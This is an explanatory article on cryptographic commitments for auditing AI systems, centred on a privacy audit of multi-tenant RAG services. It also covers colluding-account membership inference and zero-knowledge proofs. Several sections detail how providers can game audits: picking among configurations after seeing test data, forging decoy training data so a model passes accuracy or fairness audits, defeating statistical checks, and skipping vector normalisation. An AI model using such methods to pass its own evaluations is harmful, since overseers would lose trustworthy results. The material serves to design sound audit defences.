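# Committing to the embedder, index, seed and policy of an AI audit before the data is revealed

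## What is committed before an audit, and how a commitment works

An audit of an AI system has a provider, who runs the system and may gain from a favourable result, and a verifier, who checks the system and issues the verdict. The verifier may be a regulator, a hired auditor or a customer's representative. In some audit designs, the provider must publish short cryptographic values, called commitments, before anyone reveals the test queries or data. Each commitment fixes one part of the system, such as a model, a database or a list of thresholds, without showing it. After the test, the verifier checks that the provider used those parts.

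Systems that search documents are a natural subject for such audits, because their results depend on several parts that a provider could quietly change. The common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a language model answer from documents it did not learn in training. An embedder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of, say, 384 numbers), converts the user's query. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system scores the query's vector against an index, which consists of the stored vectors of all the documents and the data structure for searching them. The language model then receives the texts of the K best-scoring documents and writes the answer. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy risks in RAG, describe the technique as widely popular. The documents are often private, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025),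 in *Private-RAG*, warn that an unprotected system can leak them through its answers.

### The running example: accounts that collude

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) gives the most complete published design for an audit with advance commitments. It concerns a service with many customers, or tenants, who all share one embedder and one language model. Each tenant has its own index and many accounts, for example those of a firm's employees who search a shared pool of documents. The threat is membership inference, in which someone with an account sends queries to find out whether a particular document, such as a complaint about a colleague, is in the index.

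To blunt this, the service adds random noise to every score before it picks the winners:

$$\mathrm{Retr}(q,a)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{Score}(q,D_{t(a)})+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $a$ is the account, $D_{t(a)}$ is the index of that account's tenant, and the last term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each document. The service adds this noise to the scores before picking the K best documents. If it picked them first, its choice would already reveal the true ranking.

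Differential privacy is the usual measure of how much protection such noise gives. Take two indexes $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single document. A randomised mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Any output an observer sees is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the document as without it, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and Burnat's examples use a $\delta$ of one in a million. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, the output carries no information about the document.

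Services of this kind assess privacy for each account separately, a weakness that Burnat targets. Ten accounts on the same index have ten times as many queries as one, and they can pool the results to average out some of the noise. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the joint leakage of $k$ accounts grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$. That is less than the crudest bound, $k\varepsilon$, but well above the advertised $\varepsilon$. If a service promises $\varepsilon=1$ per account, the effective $\varepsilon$ is about 3.16 against ten colluding accounts and 7.07 against fifty, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 2.7 to about 24 and nearly 1,200, respectively. Burnat acknowledges that the square-root rate is standard theory, but its application to accounts in a RAG service is new.

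Burnat also simulated the attack, with all the accounts sending the same probe and averaging the noisy scores. Burnat measured success as the chance that the attack ranks an index containing the document above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. At a loose per-account budget of $\varepsilon=4$, this chance rose from 0.531 with one account to 0.638 with twenty. In a more realistic trial on a million web passages, the attackers saw only the five returned documents, as a user would, and did hardly better than guessing, reaching 0.539 with twenty accounts even at $\varepsilon=16$. The audit's bound is therefore a worst-case figure for the noisy scores inside the service, not a forecast of what an ordinary attacker will learn.

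The verifier wants the audit to give a trustworthy value of this bound for every coalition up to a declared size, called the coalition cap or $k_{\max}$. The arithmetic is easy, but the result is meaningless unless the provider added noise of the stated size, drew it properly, and searched the real index with the real embedder. The provider does not want to show the verifier any of these things.

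### Commitments, hashes and salts

A commitment scheme has two steps. To commit, the committer takes a message $m$ and a random string $r$, computes a short value $c=\mathrm{Commit}(m;r)$ and publishes it. To open the commitment, the committer later reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the value and check it against $c$. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare a commitment to a sealed document in safe keeping, except that people can copy and publish a commitment freely and nobody has to guard it.

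The scheme must be binding, meaning that the committer cannot feasibly open the same $c$ to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that $c$ reveals nothing about $m$. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model for deciding claims has passed an audit. Customers cannot see the model, so the company could replace it the next day. If the company has published a commitment to the audited model, it can be made to prove, for each claim, that the committed model produced the decision.

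Commitments are usually built from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which Burnat uses, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a model of several gigabytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output. A hash is binding because nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output.

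A hash that is hard to reverse can still fail to hide its input, because an attacker can guess the input and hash each guess. Burnat's audit includes a detector that groups accounts whose queries are too similar, and calibration set the similarity threshold at 0.80. Suppose a provider wanted to keep this number secret during the audit, since an attacker who knows it can keep the coalition's queries just below it. If the provider publishes SHA-256("0.80"), any reader can hash "0.00", "0.01" and so on up to "1.00" and look for a match. Those 101 attempts take a fraction of a second. A reader of Burnat's paper would need at most sixteen, because the calibration tried only sixteen thresholds. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the same warning about hashing a person's age, since an attacker can try every number from 18 to 100.

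To prevent guessing, the committer joins a salt, a secret random string, to the message before hashing. The published value becomes SHA-256(salt, "0.80"), and with a 128-bit salt an attacker must try up to $2^{128}$ salts, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, for each threshold tested. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) made this technique part of an internet standard for digital credentials. The holder of a credential reveals one field by sending its value and salt, and the other fields stay secret. Each value needs its own salt, because if two commitments shared one, opening the first would expose the second to the guessing attack. The committer must also store the salts carefully, because even an honest committer cannot open a commitment without its salt.

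In Burnat's design, the commitments to the random seed and the privacy parameters only have to bind. The seed is at least 256 bits long, so nobody can guess it, and the privacy parameters are public anyway.

### Joining several values into one message

A hash binds the committer to a string of bytes. A policy usually consists of several numbers, and converting them to that string can go wrong.

A provider might write two policy fields, the coalition cap and the length of the audit in days, one after the other as text. A cap of "1" followed by "05" days gives the string "105", and so does a cap of "10" followed by "5" days. The provider publishes the hash of this string before the audit. If the detector then reports a group of eight accounts, the provider opens the commitment as a cap of ten, and the audit passes. If the detector finds nothing, the provider opens the same commitment as a cap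 of one and advertises the smaller leakage bound that goes with it. A stronger hash function or a salt would not prevent this, because both readings come from the same string.

PyCryptodome's *TupleHash128*, a documentation page for a Python cryptography library, shows how this could cost a bank money. The bank authorises a deposit by hashing the word "deposit", the amount and the user's name, joined into one string. A thief registers the user name "000joe" and asks for a transfer of 100. The bank hashes "deposit100000joe", which gives the thief a valid authorisation to pay 100,000 to joe.

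There are two simple remedies. Fixed-width encoding gives every field the same number of characters, so a cap of 1 with 5 days becomes "00010005" and a cap of 10 with 5 days becomes "00100005". Length-marked encoding puts each field's length in front of it, giving "1:1" and "2:05" in the first case and "2:10" and "1:5" in the second. *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a standard from the US standards agency NIST, uses length-marked encoding in its TupleHash function, which encodes each string separately and so gives different results for ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd").

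An encoding also has to be canonical, meaning that each value can be written in only one permitted way. Otherwise an honest provider who committed to "0.80" and later supplies "0.8" fails the check. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, specify the encoding for their audit protocol, in which the holder of a private dataset makes the commitment. They prescribe fixed-width integers, a canonical format, and a tag at the front of each hash that names its purpose, and they wrote a second, independent implementation to confirm that the two agree. Burnat's formulas only join the fields with a concatenation sign, so anyone who builds the system has to add an encoding rule.

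### Merkle trees and zero-knowledge proofs

A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one vector in a committed index without receiving all the others. A single hash over the whole index would also bind the provider to it, but the verifier would need every vector to check one. For an index of four document vectors, the provider hashes each vector to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, hashes these in pairs to get $h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2)$ and $h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4)$, and then computes the root $H(h_{12},h_{34})$. The provider publishes only the root. To show that the third vector belongs to the committed index, the provider supplies that vector together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier computes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and compares it with the published one.

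Each doubling of the index adds one hash to this check. An index of 100,000 documents needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, and an index of a million needs 20. Burnat suggests a Merkle tree for each tenant's index, and *OVIG* (2026), a design for auditing how a provider trained a model, uses a Merkle root to commit to the saved states of the training run. Karamuk and colleagues don't use a tree. Their commitment lists the salted hash of every item, which at 67 bytes an item takes 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items, compared with 32 bytes for a root. Documents with guessable content need a salt in a tree too, because checking one entry exposes the hashes of its neighbours.

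This assumes that the committer eventually opens the commitment. A RAG provider does not want to reveal its index or embedder to anyone. Revealing the random seed would also let a verifier work out the noise, subtract it from the noisy scores and recover the information that the noise protects.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the difficulty by convincing a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Ben, who is colour-blind, holds two balls that look identical to him, and Anna claims that they differ in colour. Ben puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he did. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced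 that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

*Sok* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a survey of verifiable machine learning across organisations, gives the three properties that such a proof must have. An honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier (completeness), a false statement is accepted with at most a negligible probability (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Modern proof systems replace the rounds of questions with one short proof that anyone can check later, and they can handle statements about long computations. A statement in Burnat's audit is roughly: "I know a seed whose hash is the published value, and I computed the noise for this query from that seed." Without the published commitment, the provider could prove the same thing about any seed it chose.

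The proofs also fix a problem that Kroll and colleagues noticed with plain commitments. A committer can publish random bytes that correspond to no message, or refuse to open a commitment. An overseer would then know that the committer had misbehaved, but not how, and could only assume the worst. A committer who has to supply a valid proof before opening the commitment must have the information needed to open it.

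### From visa lotteries to retrieval systems

The proposal to bind automated decision-makers in this way is about ten years old. *Accountable Algorithms*, which appeared in print in 2017, covers government and business software that approves loans, selects taxpayers for audit or grants visas. It aims to guarantee what it calls procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies the same rules in every case. Publishing the source code does not guarantee this. As a summary of the work on the law blog Balkinization explains, an outsider cannot tell from a lottery's code whether the organisers ran it once or ran it many times and kept the result they liked.

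In their scheme, the decision-maker commits to the source code of its decision policy, the input data of each case, and the outcome of each case. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Only the policy has to be fixed before the cases arrive. The decision-maker commits to the inputs and outcomes as it makes the decisions.

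The software must compute all its random choices from one recorded seed, so that others can replay the run. Kroll and colleagues suggest making this seed by mixing a random value that the decision-maker committed to far in advance with values from outside, such as a number from a trusted third party and an identifier of the person concerned.

The paper's worked example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and in the 2012 edition programming errors led the State Department to announce wrong results. Under the proposal, the department would publish a commitment to the source code in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, long before the draw, along with a commitment to all the applications. It would also publish a random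 value of its own before applications opened, and combine it with numbers drawn at a public ceremony. The paper also mentions that one could commit to the contents of a search engine's index, but does not develop that example.

### The five values and the order of events

Burnat's audit applies the same idea to a RAG service. The provider is the committer throughout, and it publishes five values before the audit window, the period in which the audited queries arrive:

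- The embedder commitment ties the provider to one model for turning texts into vectors, along with the tokenizer and prompt template that go with it.
- The index commitment, one for each tenant, stops the provider from answering audited queries out of a different set of document vectors.
- The seed commitment fixes the source of all the noise, so that the provider cannot pick convenient noise once it has seen a query.
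- The empty-ledger commitment marks the starting point of the log in which the provider will record every query.
- The policy commitment covers the noise level, the privacy parameters, the coalition cap and the audit window itself, so the provider cannot move the pass mark later.

The workload (the queries or test data of the audit) may appear once the provider has published the five values. In Burnat's design, the workload consists of the live queries that accounts send while the window is open, rather than a finished test set. The provider answers each query, produces a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed parts, and adds an entry to the ledger. When the window closes, the provider also reports the largest group of accounts that seem to have acted together. The verifier then confirms that all five values were public in time, checks all the proofs or a random sample, compares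 the reported group with the coalition cap, and issues either a failure or a pass with a leakage bound.

Other designs follow the same sequence of commit, reveal, run and check, even where the parties or the objects differ. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which the parties first fix the model, the evaluation rules and the method for generating test cases. A later public event, such as a lottery draw, then determines which cases the model will face. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the data holder commits to the dataset, and a public source of random numbers selects the items for inspection a few seconds later. But Luck and colleagues describe a group of published schemes for certifying models in which the auditor sends the provider the test data before the provider commits to a model.

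## Why the commitments must come before the data

A provider who sees the test data before committing to a model can follow every cryptographic rule and still cheat by choosing a model to suit that data. The commitment is still binding, the proofs are valid, and customers get the same model that the verifier tested. The advantage is modest if the provider can only choose among a few existing configurations, but nearly total if it has time to build a new model to fit the test.

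### Picking the best of several configurations

An audit test might give each inadequate configuration of a RAG service a 5% chance of passing by luck. A provider that commits to such a configuration before seeing the test data gets one chance, but a provider that already has the data can privately run twenty of them, with different embedders, prompts or thresholds, and commit to one that passes. If the twenty results are independent, they all fail with probability $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$, so the provider finds a pass 64% of the time.

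Twenty configurations of one system are rarely independent. Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, which keeps the provider's chance of passing closer to 5%. A verifier who doesn't know how similar the configurations are can use the union bound: the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the test guarantees nothing. To bring the bound back to 5%, the verifier would need a test that an inadequate configuration has only a 1 in 400 chance of passing.

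A stricter test needs more cases, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the number. Let $p$ be a configuration's true error rate and $\hat p$ its error rate on $n$ randomly drawn test cases. For a configuration fixed before the draw,

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p-p|\ge\delta\big]\le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With $M$ candidate configurations, the union bound multiplies the right-hand side by $M$. To keep the chance of a misleading estimate below $\alpha$ for all of them at once, the verifier needs

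$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the verifier wants to know the error rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, so that $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.05. The verifier then needs 738 test cases for one fixed configuration, or 2,120 if the provider may pick the best of 1,000 configurations after seeing the data. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates $M$ adds only about 461 cases, because the required number of cases grows with the logarithm of $M$.

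Instead of insisting on a single committed configuration, the verifier can therefore let the provider choose after the data is revealed and correct for the number of choices. Researchers routinely correct for multiple comparisons. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (Türkel, Korkmaz and Bayrak, 2026) applies Holm's correction to fourteen planned comparisons between components of a RAG system. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by fourteen, the next by thirteen, and so on. Ten of the fourteen differences remained significant.

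This only works if the list of candidates existed before anyone saw the data and the verifier knows how long it was. A provider that experiments in private can report three attempts after making three hundred. Even an honest count is too low if each attempt builds on the results of the last, because different results could have led the provider to many configurations it never ran. The provider could solve both problems by publishing a Merkle root of the whole candidate list before the test, which is a looser commitment but still one made in advance.

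The correction is useless once the provider can train a model on the test data, because every model that training could produce is then a candidate. A one-megabyte model file has eight million bits, so it has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. With that many candidates, the formula would require about 1.1 billion test cases.

### How far results move with the configuration

How much a provider gains by picking among ready-made configurations depends on how much their performance differs. Recent studies have measured these differences for each part a RAG provider might commit to.

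The embedder largely determines which documents the system finds. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran 100 queries against the same 5,000 web passages with three well-regarded embedders and compared the top 50 results. They searched exhaustively, so that only the embedder could cause a difference. Any two embedders shared 43% to 54% of their results. They also ranked the shared documents differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.32 and 0.38. These figures measure disagreement, not quality, so they don't show how much a provider could raise a score by switching embedders.

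Türkel and colleagues measured answer quality by asking 300 questions about three Turkish documents, using every combination of five embedders, two language models and three methods of cutting the documents into passages. Another language model graded the 9,000 answers. Accuracy averaged 68.1%, and the best of the thirty combinations reached 87.0%. Much of the variation came from one outdated embedder, which averaged 27.6%. The four modern ones averaged between 75.8% and 80.0%, and which of them was best depended on the cutting method. Their scores differed by at most 1.3 points with a method that kept tables whole, but by up to 7.2 points with fixed-length passages.

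If the 300 questions were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 7.8 points for the accuracy of a combination chosen beforehand and 10.9 points for the best of thirty combinations.

Evidence on how much the random seed matters is mixed. A training seed sets a model's random starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved benchmark scores by about twice the 3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-item test. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method based on majority voting on the same 175 problems with three seeds. The model learned to solve 20 new problems and forgot 11 with the first seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third. Anyone free to report only the first seed could present a harmful method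 as useful. A rival method improved the model on all three seeds.

Rankings can be just as unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) covers 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders, a tool researchers use to interpret language models. On nine of the metrics, each of three seeds produced a different winner, and on another nine all three produced the same one. But scores varied little with the seed in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video and images. The model always chose its most probable next word, and the standard deviation of its scores across three seeds was below 0.5 points on every task measured. The choice of test items was a much larger source of error.

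The evidence on prompts comes mostly from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. A researcher free to pick the model and prompt afterwards could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. The researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. Audits that use a language model as grader, such as the one by Türkel and colleagues, have the same weakness.

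Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen configuration misleads an honest researcher. The strongest predictor of error was how close the result was to the significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation. A free choice of configuration therefore helps a provider most when its honest result would be close to the pass mark.

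The choice of pass mark can matter more than the choice of system. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) froze the predictions of systems that extract relations between people, places and organisations from documents, and changed only the scoring rules. Each system gives a candidate relation a score, and a threshold, or pass mark, turns the score into yes or no. The ranking of two systems reversed in 13 of 57 checks. Ten of these reversals came from replacing each system's own threshold with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so they reflect one recurring ambiguity rather than ten separate ones. For one family of systems, the fixed cut-off lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, by 47 to 61 points. Of the ten published papers whose thresholds Lu and colleagues could classify, seven used an adaptive threshold, one used a fixed one, and two did not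 say.

### Building a model around a known test

Picking among existing configurations is a weak form of cheating compared with the attack that Luck and colleagues describe, in which the provider trains a model specifically to pass. They define it as a game between a provider and an honest auditor:

1. The auditor draws an audit set at random from the population of cases and gives it to the provider.
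2. The provider produces a model and a training dataset.
3. The auditor checks whether the model passes on the audit set, for example by getting at least 95% of the cases right.

The provider wins if its model passes the audit, lacks the audited property in the population as a whole, and serves the provider's private aim. In the paper's example, the provider is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and wants a model that denies more than 90% of them. In the game, the commitments and proofs are perfect, so the provider cannot win by breaking the cryptography.

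To win, the insurer forges training data around the audit set. It starts with the audit claims and their correct decisions. Then, for each audit claim and each numerical feature, it adds two decoys labeled "deny", one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. Suppose the audit set contains a valid claim for $2,000 by a 40-year-old. The decoys are claims for $2,000 at ages 39 and 41, and claims for $1,999 and $2,001 at age 40. With $d$ features, each audit claim gets $2d$ decoys.

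The insurer then trains a decision tree on this data in the ordinary way. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the claimant is over 35, until each case reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Luck and colleagues prove that if training continues until all the training cases in each leaf have the same label, the tree approves a claim only if all its features lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of those of some audit claim.

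Each question splits the space of claims at one value of one feature, so each leaf is a box. An "approve" leaf must contain a valid audit claim, because no other training case has that label. If the box also contained a claim that differed from the audit claim by more than $\varepsilon$ in some feature, one of the decoys for that feature would lie between the two and so be in the box. But decoys are labeled "deny", and all training cases in a leaf have the same label. Every claim in the box must therefore be within $\varepsilon$ of the audit claim in every feature.

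The finished tree decides every audit claim correctly and denies almost all other claims. A zero-knowledge proof of correct training would not expose the insurer, because the insurer did train the tree correctly on the data it committed to.

A variant of the attack defeats fairness audits. Demographic parity requires a model to approve two groups, such as men and women, at the same rate. The provider labels the audit cases at random, so both groups have about the same approval rate on the test. It labels the decoys by group, so the tree approves one group and rejects the other away from the audit points.

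Luck and colleagues tried the accuracy attack on six public datasets, including census, credit and criminal-justice records. They set aside 30% of each as fresh data and used 1,000 records as the audit set, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In the most extreme result, a model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on the fresh data. They ran the fairness attack on three datasets with sex as the protected attribute. The gap in approval rates was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the largest possible, on fresh data.

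The 30% figure comes from a model that Luck and colleagues trained to be wrong, using decoys given the opposite of the correct label. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and few providers would want such a model. The insurer's version is more realistic. On employment records from a US census survey, the denial rate looked normal on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh data. Accuracy on fresh data fell only to about 60%, because "deny" was the right answer in roughly that share of cases.

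The theorem covers only decision trees. For XGBoost, a method that combines hundreds of trees, the attack worked after the attackers included $2d$ copies of the audit set to outweigh the decoys. Neural networks were harder to control. On the same employment records, a network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out data over ten runs. Embedders are neural networks, so the evidence that such an attack would work on a RAG system is weaker than the results for trees suggest.

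### Partial knowledge and statistical checks

Luck and colleagues report that the attacks on accuracy and fairness remain effective even when only a small fraction of the audit data has leaked to the provider. However, their experiments used a single setting to control both the share of audit points with decoys and the share of other training labels that they flipped, so the results don't isolate the effect of the leak.

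If the provider knows a fraction $q$ of the audit set and the model has accuracy $a$ on everything else, its expected accuracy on the audit is $q+(1-q)a$. To reach a pass mark of 95%, the provider must know half of the audit set if the model's true accuracy is 90%, and about 93% of it if the true accuracy is 30%. A small leak can therefore be enough for a borderline model to pass, but not for a very bad one.

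Another possible defence is to test whether the training data resemble the audit data. Welch's t-test checks whether two samples have the same average by dividing the difference between their averages by the expected random variation. Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of such tests, so the provider would not have to reveal its training data.

The provider can defeat this test by adding more copies of the audit set to the forged training data. The decoys still shape the tree, but they make up a smaller share of the data, so each feature's average moves towards that of the audit set. Luck and colleagues prove that with enough copies, the forged data pass Welch's t-test for every feature at any significance level. In their experiments, the test never flagged the forged data, although it should flag about 5% of honest datasets by chance. For age in one of the employment groups,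 the test statistic was 0.65 with honest data and 0.003 with forged data.

A match that close could arouse suspicion, as could thousands of duplicate records. Their proof covers statistics that depend on the proportions of different kinds of record, such as averages and variances, but not a count of exact duplicates. However, Luck and colleagues point out that an attacker can settle for a less perfect match, at some risk of failing the audit. A provider could also alter each copy slightly to avoid exact duplicates.

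### Which published schemes are exposed

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models without revealing them and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six don't specify when the provider sees the audit data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which a provider could download before training. These three would be safe with fresh data.

The other three rely on data that the provider controls. One certifies the fairness of a decision tree on the provider's own training data and assumes that the provider commits to the real data. In another, the provider generates the audit set as synthetic data modelled on its training records. The last certifies that training was differentially private. The attack on it needs no knowledge of any audit set, so requiring the provider to commit before the data is revealed would not stop it.

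Three schemes withstand the attack. In Kang and colleagues' protocol for neural networks, the provider commits to the model and the client commits to the test set. Both put down a deposit, the client reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. The client's commitment prevents it from switching to a harder test after seeing the provider's commitment. The other two schemes, OATH and FairProof, check the queries that real customers send once the model is in use. FairProof gives customers no assurance before then.

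The proofs in these schemes establish how a model performs on a particular dataset, and the mistake is to read them as evidence about other data. Luck and colleagues do not say that any of the cryptography is wrong.

### Committing first and sampling afterwards

Their remedy is to have the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws $n$ random cases from the population and sends them over. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those cases. The provider can no longer forge, because it would have to build decoys around points that nobody has drawn yet.

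The accompanying theorem turns the quality of the test into a guarantee about the model. Suppose the auditor will tolerate a true error rate of $t$ and passes any model whose measured error is at most $t+\delta$. Then two statements hold, each with a failure probability of at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, apart from the tiny error of the proof system itself:

- An honest provider whose model has a true error rate of $t$ or less will pass.
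- A model with a true error rate above $t+2\delta$ will fail, however its provider behaves.

With 738 cases and a tolerance of 5%, the auditor passes models whose measured error is 10% or less and can be 95% confident of rejecting any whose true error exceeds 15%. That guarantee is loose, and Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases with $\delta=0.02$, or 40,000 with $\delta=0.01$, which brings both failure probabilities below one in a thousand. Using 40,000 cases narrows the range from 5–15% to 5–7%. Demographic parity needs more data, because the auditor has to estimate two approval rates, and the size of the smaller group limits the precision.

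In the proof of the theorem, binding means that the provider can use only one model once it has sent the commitment. If the provider were replayed from that moment with a different audit set and used a different model, it would have opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out. Because the audit set is drawn independently of the model, a bad model passes only if the random draw happens to favour it, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that.

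If the provider has seen the audit set before committing, the commitment still binds, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because it assumes that the model was fixed before the draw. The audit data must be independent of everything that went into the commitment, including the training data. An auditor who reuses a test set loses this independence as soon as one provider has seen it. Independence is also lost if the provider can influence the draw, for instance by trying many commitments until one produces a convenient sample (grinding).

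Independence is hard to maintain. Luck and colleagues list three ways to do it: collect fresh data for every audit, hide the audit set from the provider during the test through joint encrypted computation, or audit continuously on customers' queries. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the cases, so it does not cover different kinds of queries that customers may send later.

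In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to preregister a language-model analysis of an existing dataset when fresh data are unavailable. Registering only the prompt and settings offers little protection, because the researcher can first try them out on the same model and data. Instead, the researcher would register the whole analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

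Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations on two tasks where the true effect was zero. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it produced an effect of at least three percentage points. In one task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) did not reproduce on the next model, and in the other, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not. When they registered an experiment and waited for the next release, six of seven hacks disappeared. A researcher who registered the most promising configuration still failed at least 60% of the time.

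Luck explains much of this. The second task asked which of two days' food had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days, and at least 53 answers in the desired direction counted as a hack. A model that answered at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a carry-over rate of 27% is roughly what chance would produce. But a prompt that biases every model in the same direction would still work even if the commitments came before the data.

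Burnat's audit also needs the commitments to come before the data, but for a narrower purpose. Its verdict concerns the queries that arrive during the audit window, so the verifier does not have to generalise from a sample to a population. But a provider who had not yet fixed the policy could still fit it to the outcome. If the largest group of colluding accounts the detector found had eight members, the provider would declare a coalition cap of eight. The audit would then pass with the smallest bound available, about 2.83 for a per-account $\varepsilon$ of 1, and it would have passed whatever number the detector reported.

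## Committing to the embedding model

Before the audit window opens, Burnat's provider commits to the embedder by publishing

$$C_{\mathrm{emb}}=H(\mathrm{Emb}\,\|\,\mathrm{prompt\_tmpl}\,\|\,\mathrm{tokenizer}\,\|\,\mathrm{schema}(D)),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256 and the double bars join the parts into one string. Each part rules out a different way of changing the search results.

- **Emb** is the model itself, in practice a file of numerical weights. If the provider left it out, it could answer the audited queries with another embedder. In the comparison by Wang and Tallent, that replaced about half of the top 50 results.
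- **The prompt template** is fixed text that the system puts around the user's words. Many embedders expect an instruction in front of each query, and a new instruction moves every query vector while the weights stay the same.
- **The tokenizer** cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The model receives only the numbers. A provider free to edit the tokenizer could map a complainant's name to the number for "unknown", and searches for that name would stop finding the complaint.
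- **The schema** records how many documents each tenant has and where one tenant's documents end and the next tenant's begin. It stops the provider from redrawing those boundaries later.

The formula contains no salt, so the guessing attack works whenever the embedder is public. Burnat ran some of the experiments with bge-small-en-v1.5, which anyone can download. An outsider who knows or guesses the other three parts could identify such a model from the commitment.

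### What the formula leaves out

Two services can load identical weights and still produce different vectors if their other settings differ. An embedder computes one vector for each piece of the text, and a pooling rule combines them, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the first. A length limit determines how much of a long document the model processes. Normalisation scales the combined vector to length 1. Burnat's formula includes none of these steps, so whether the commitment covers them depends on what the provider puts in the file called Emb.

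Normalisation is the most serious omission, because the privacy bound depends on it. Burnat sets the noise by assuming that every vector has length 1, which limits how far one document can change the scores. A provider could skip this step and its weights and tokenizer would still match the commitment. If its vectors then had length 10, the scores would be a hundred times larger, and noise of the advertised size would hide very little.

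Numerical precision matters too. Wang and Tallent ran three embedders in several number formats and found that every change of format shifted the vectors. Switching off the GPU software's "deterministic" mode did not change the vectors, and it made the models 10–15% faster.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, give the most detailed list of what to fix. They study small offline devices that receive signed packages of text with ready-made vectors, so their committer is the publisher of the package. Their list and Burnat's formula together give this checklist:

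| What the commitment should cover | What the provider could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| All weights, with the exact model revision | Use another model or an edited one |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary | Make chosen words unsearchable |
| Prompt templates for queries and documents | Move all the query vectors |
| Length limit, truncation and padding | Ignore the end of long documents |
| Pooling and normalisation | Produce scores too large for the noise |
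| Number format | Run a cheaper, coarser version |
| Compiled program, runtime and firmware versions | Blame a mismatch on an update |
| Processor model and batch settings | Blame a mismatch on the hardware |
| Byte format of the vectors, and the hash function | Dispute whether two vectors are equal |
| Tenant schema | Redraw the boundaries between tenants |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis add that the verifier needs an independent source for the agreed configuration. A provider's signature proves only who declared a configuration.

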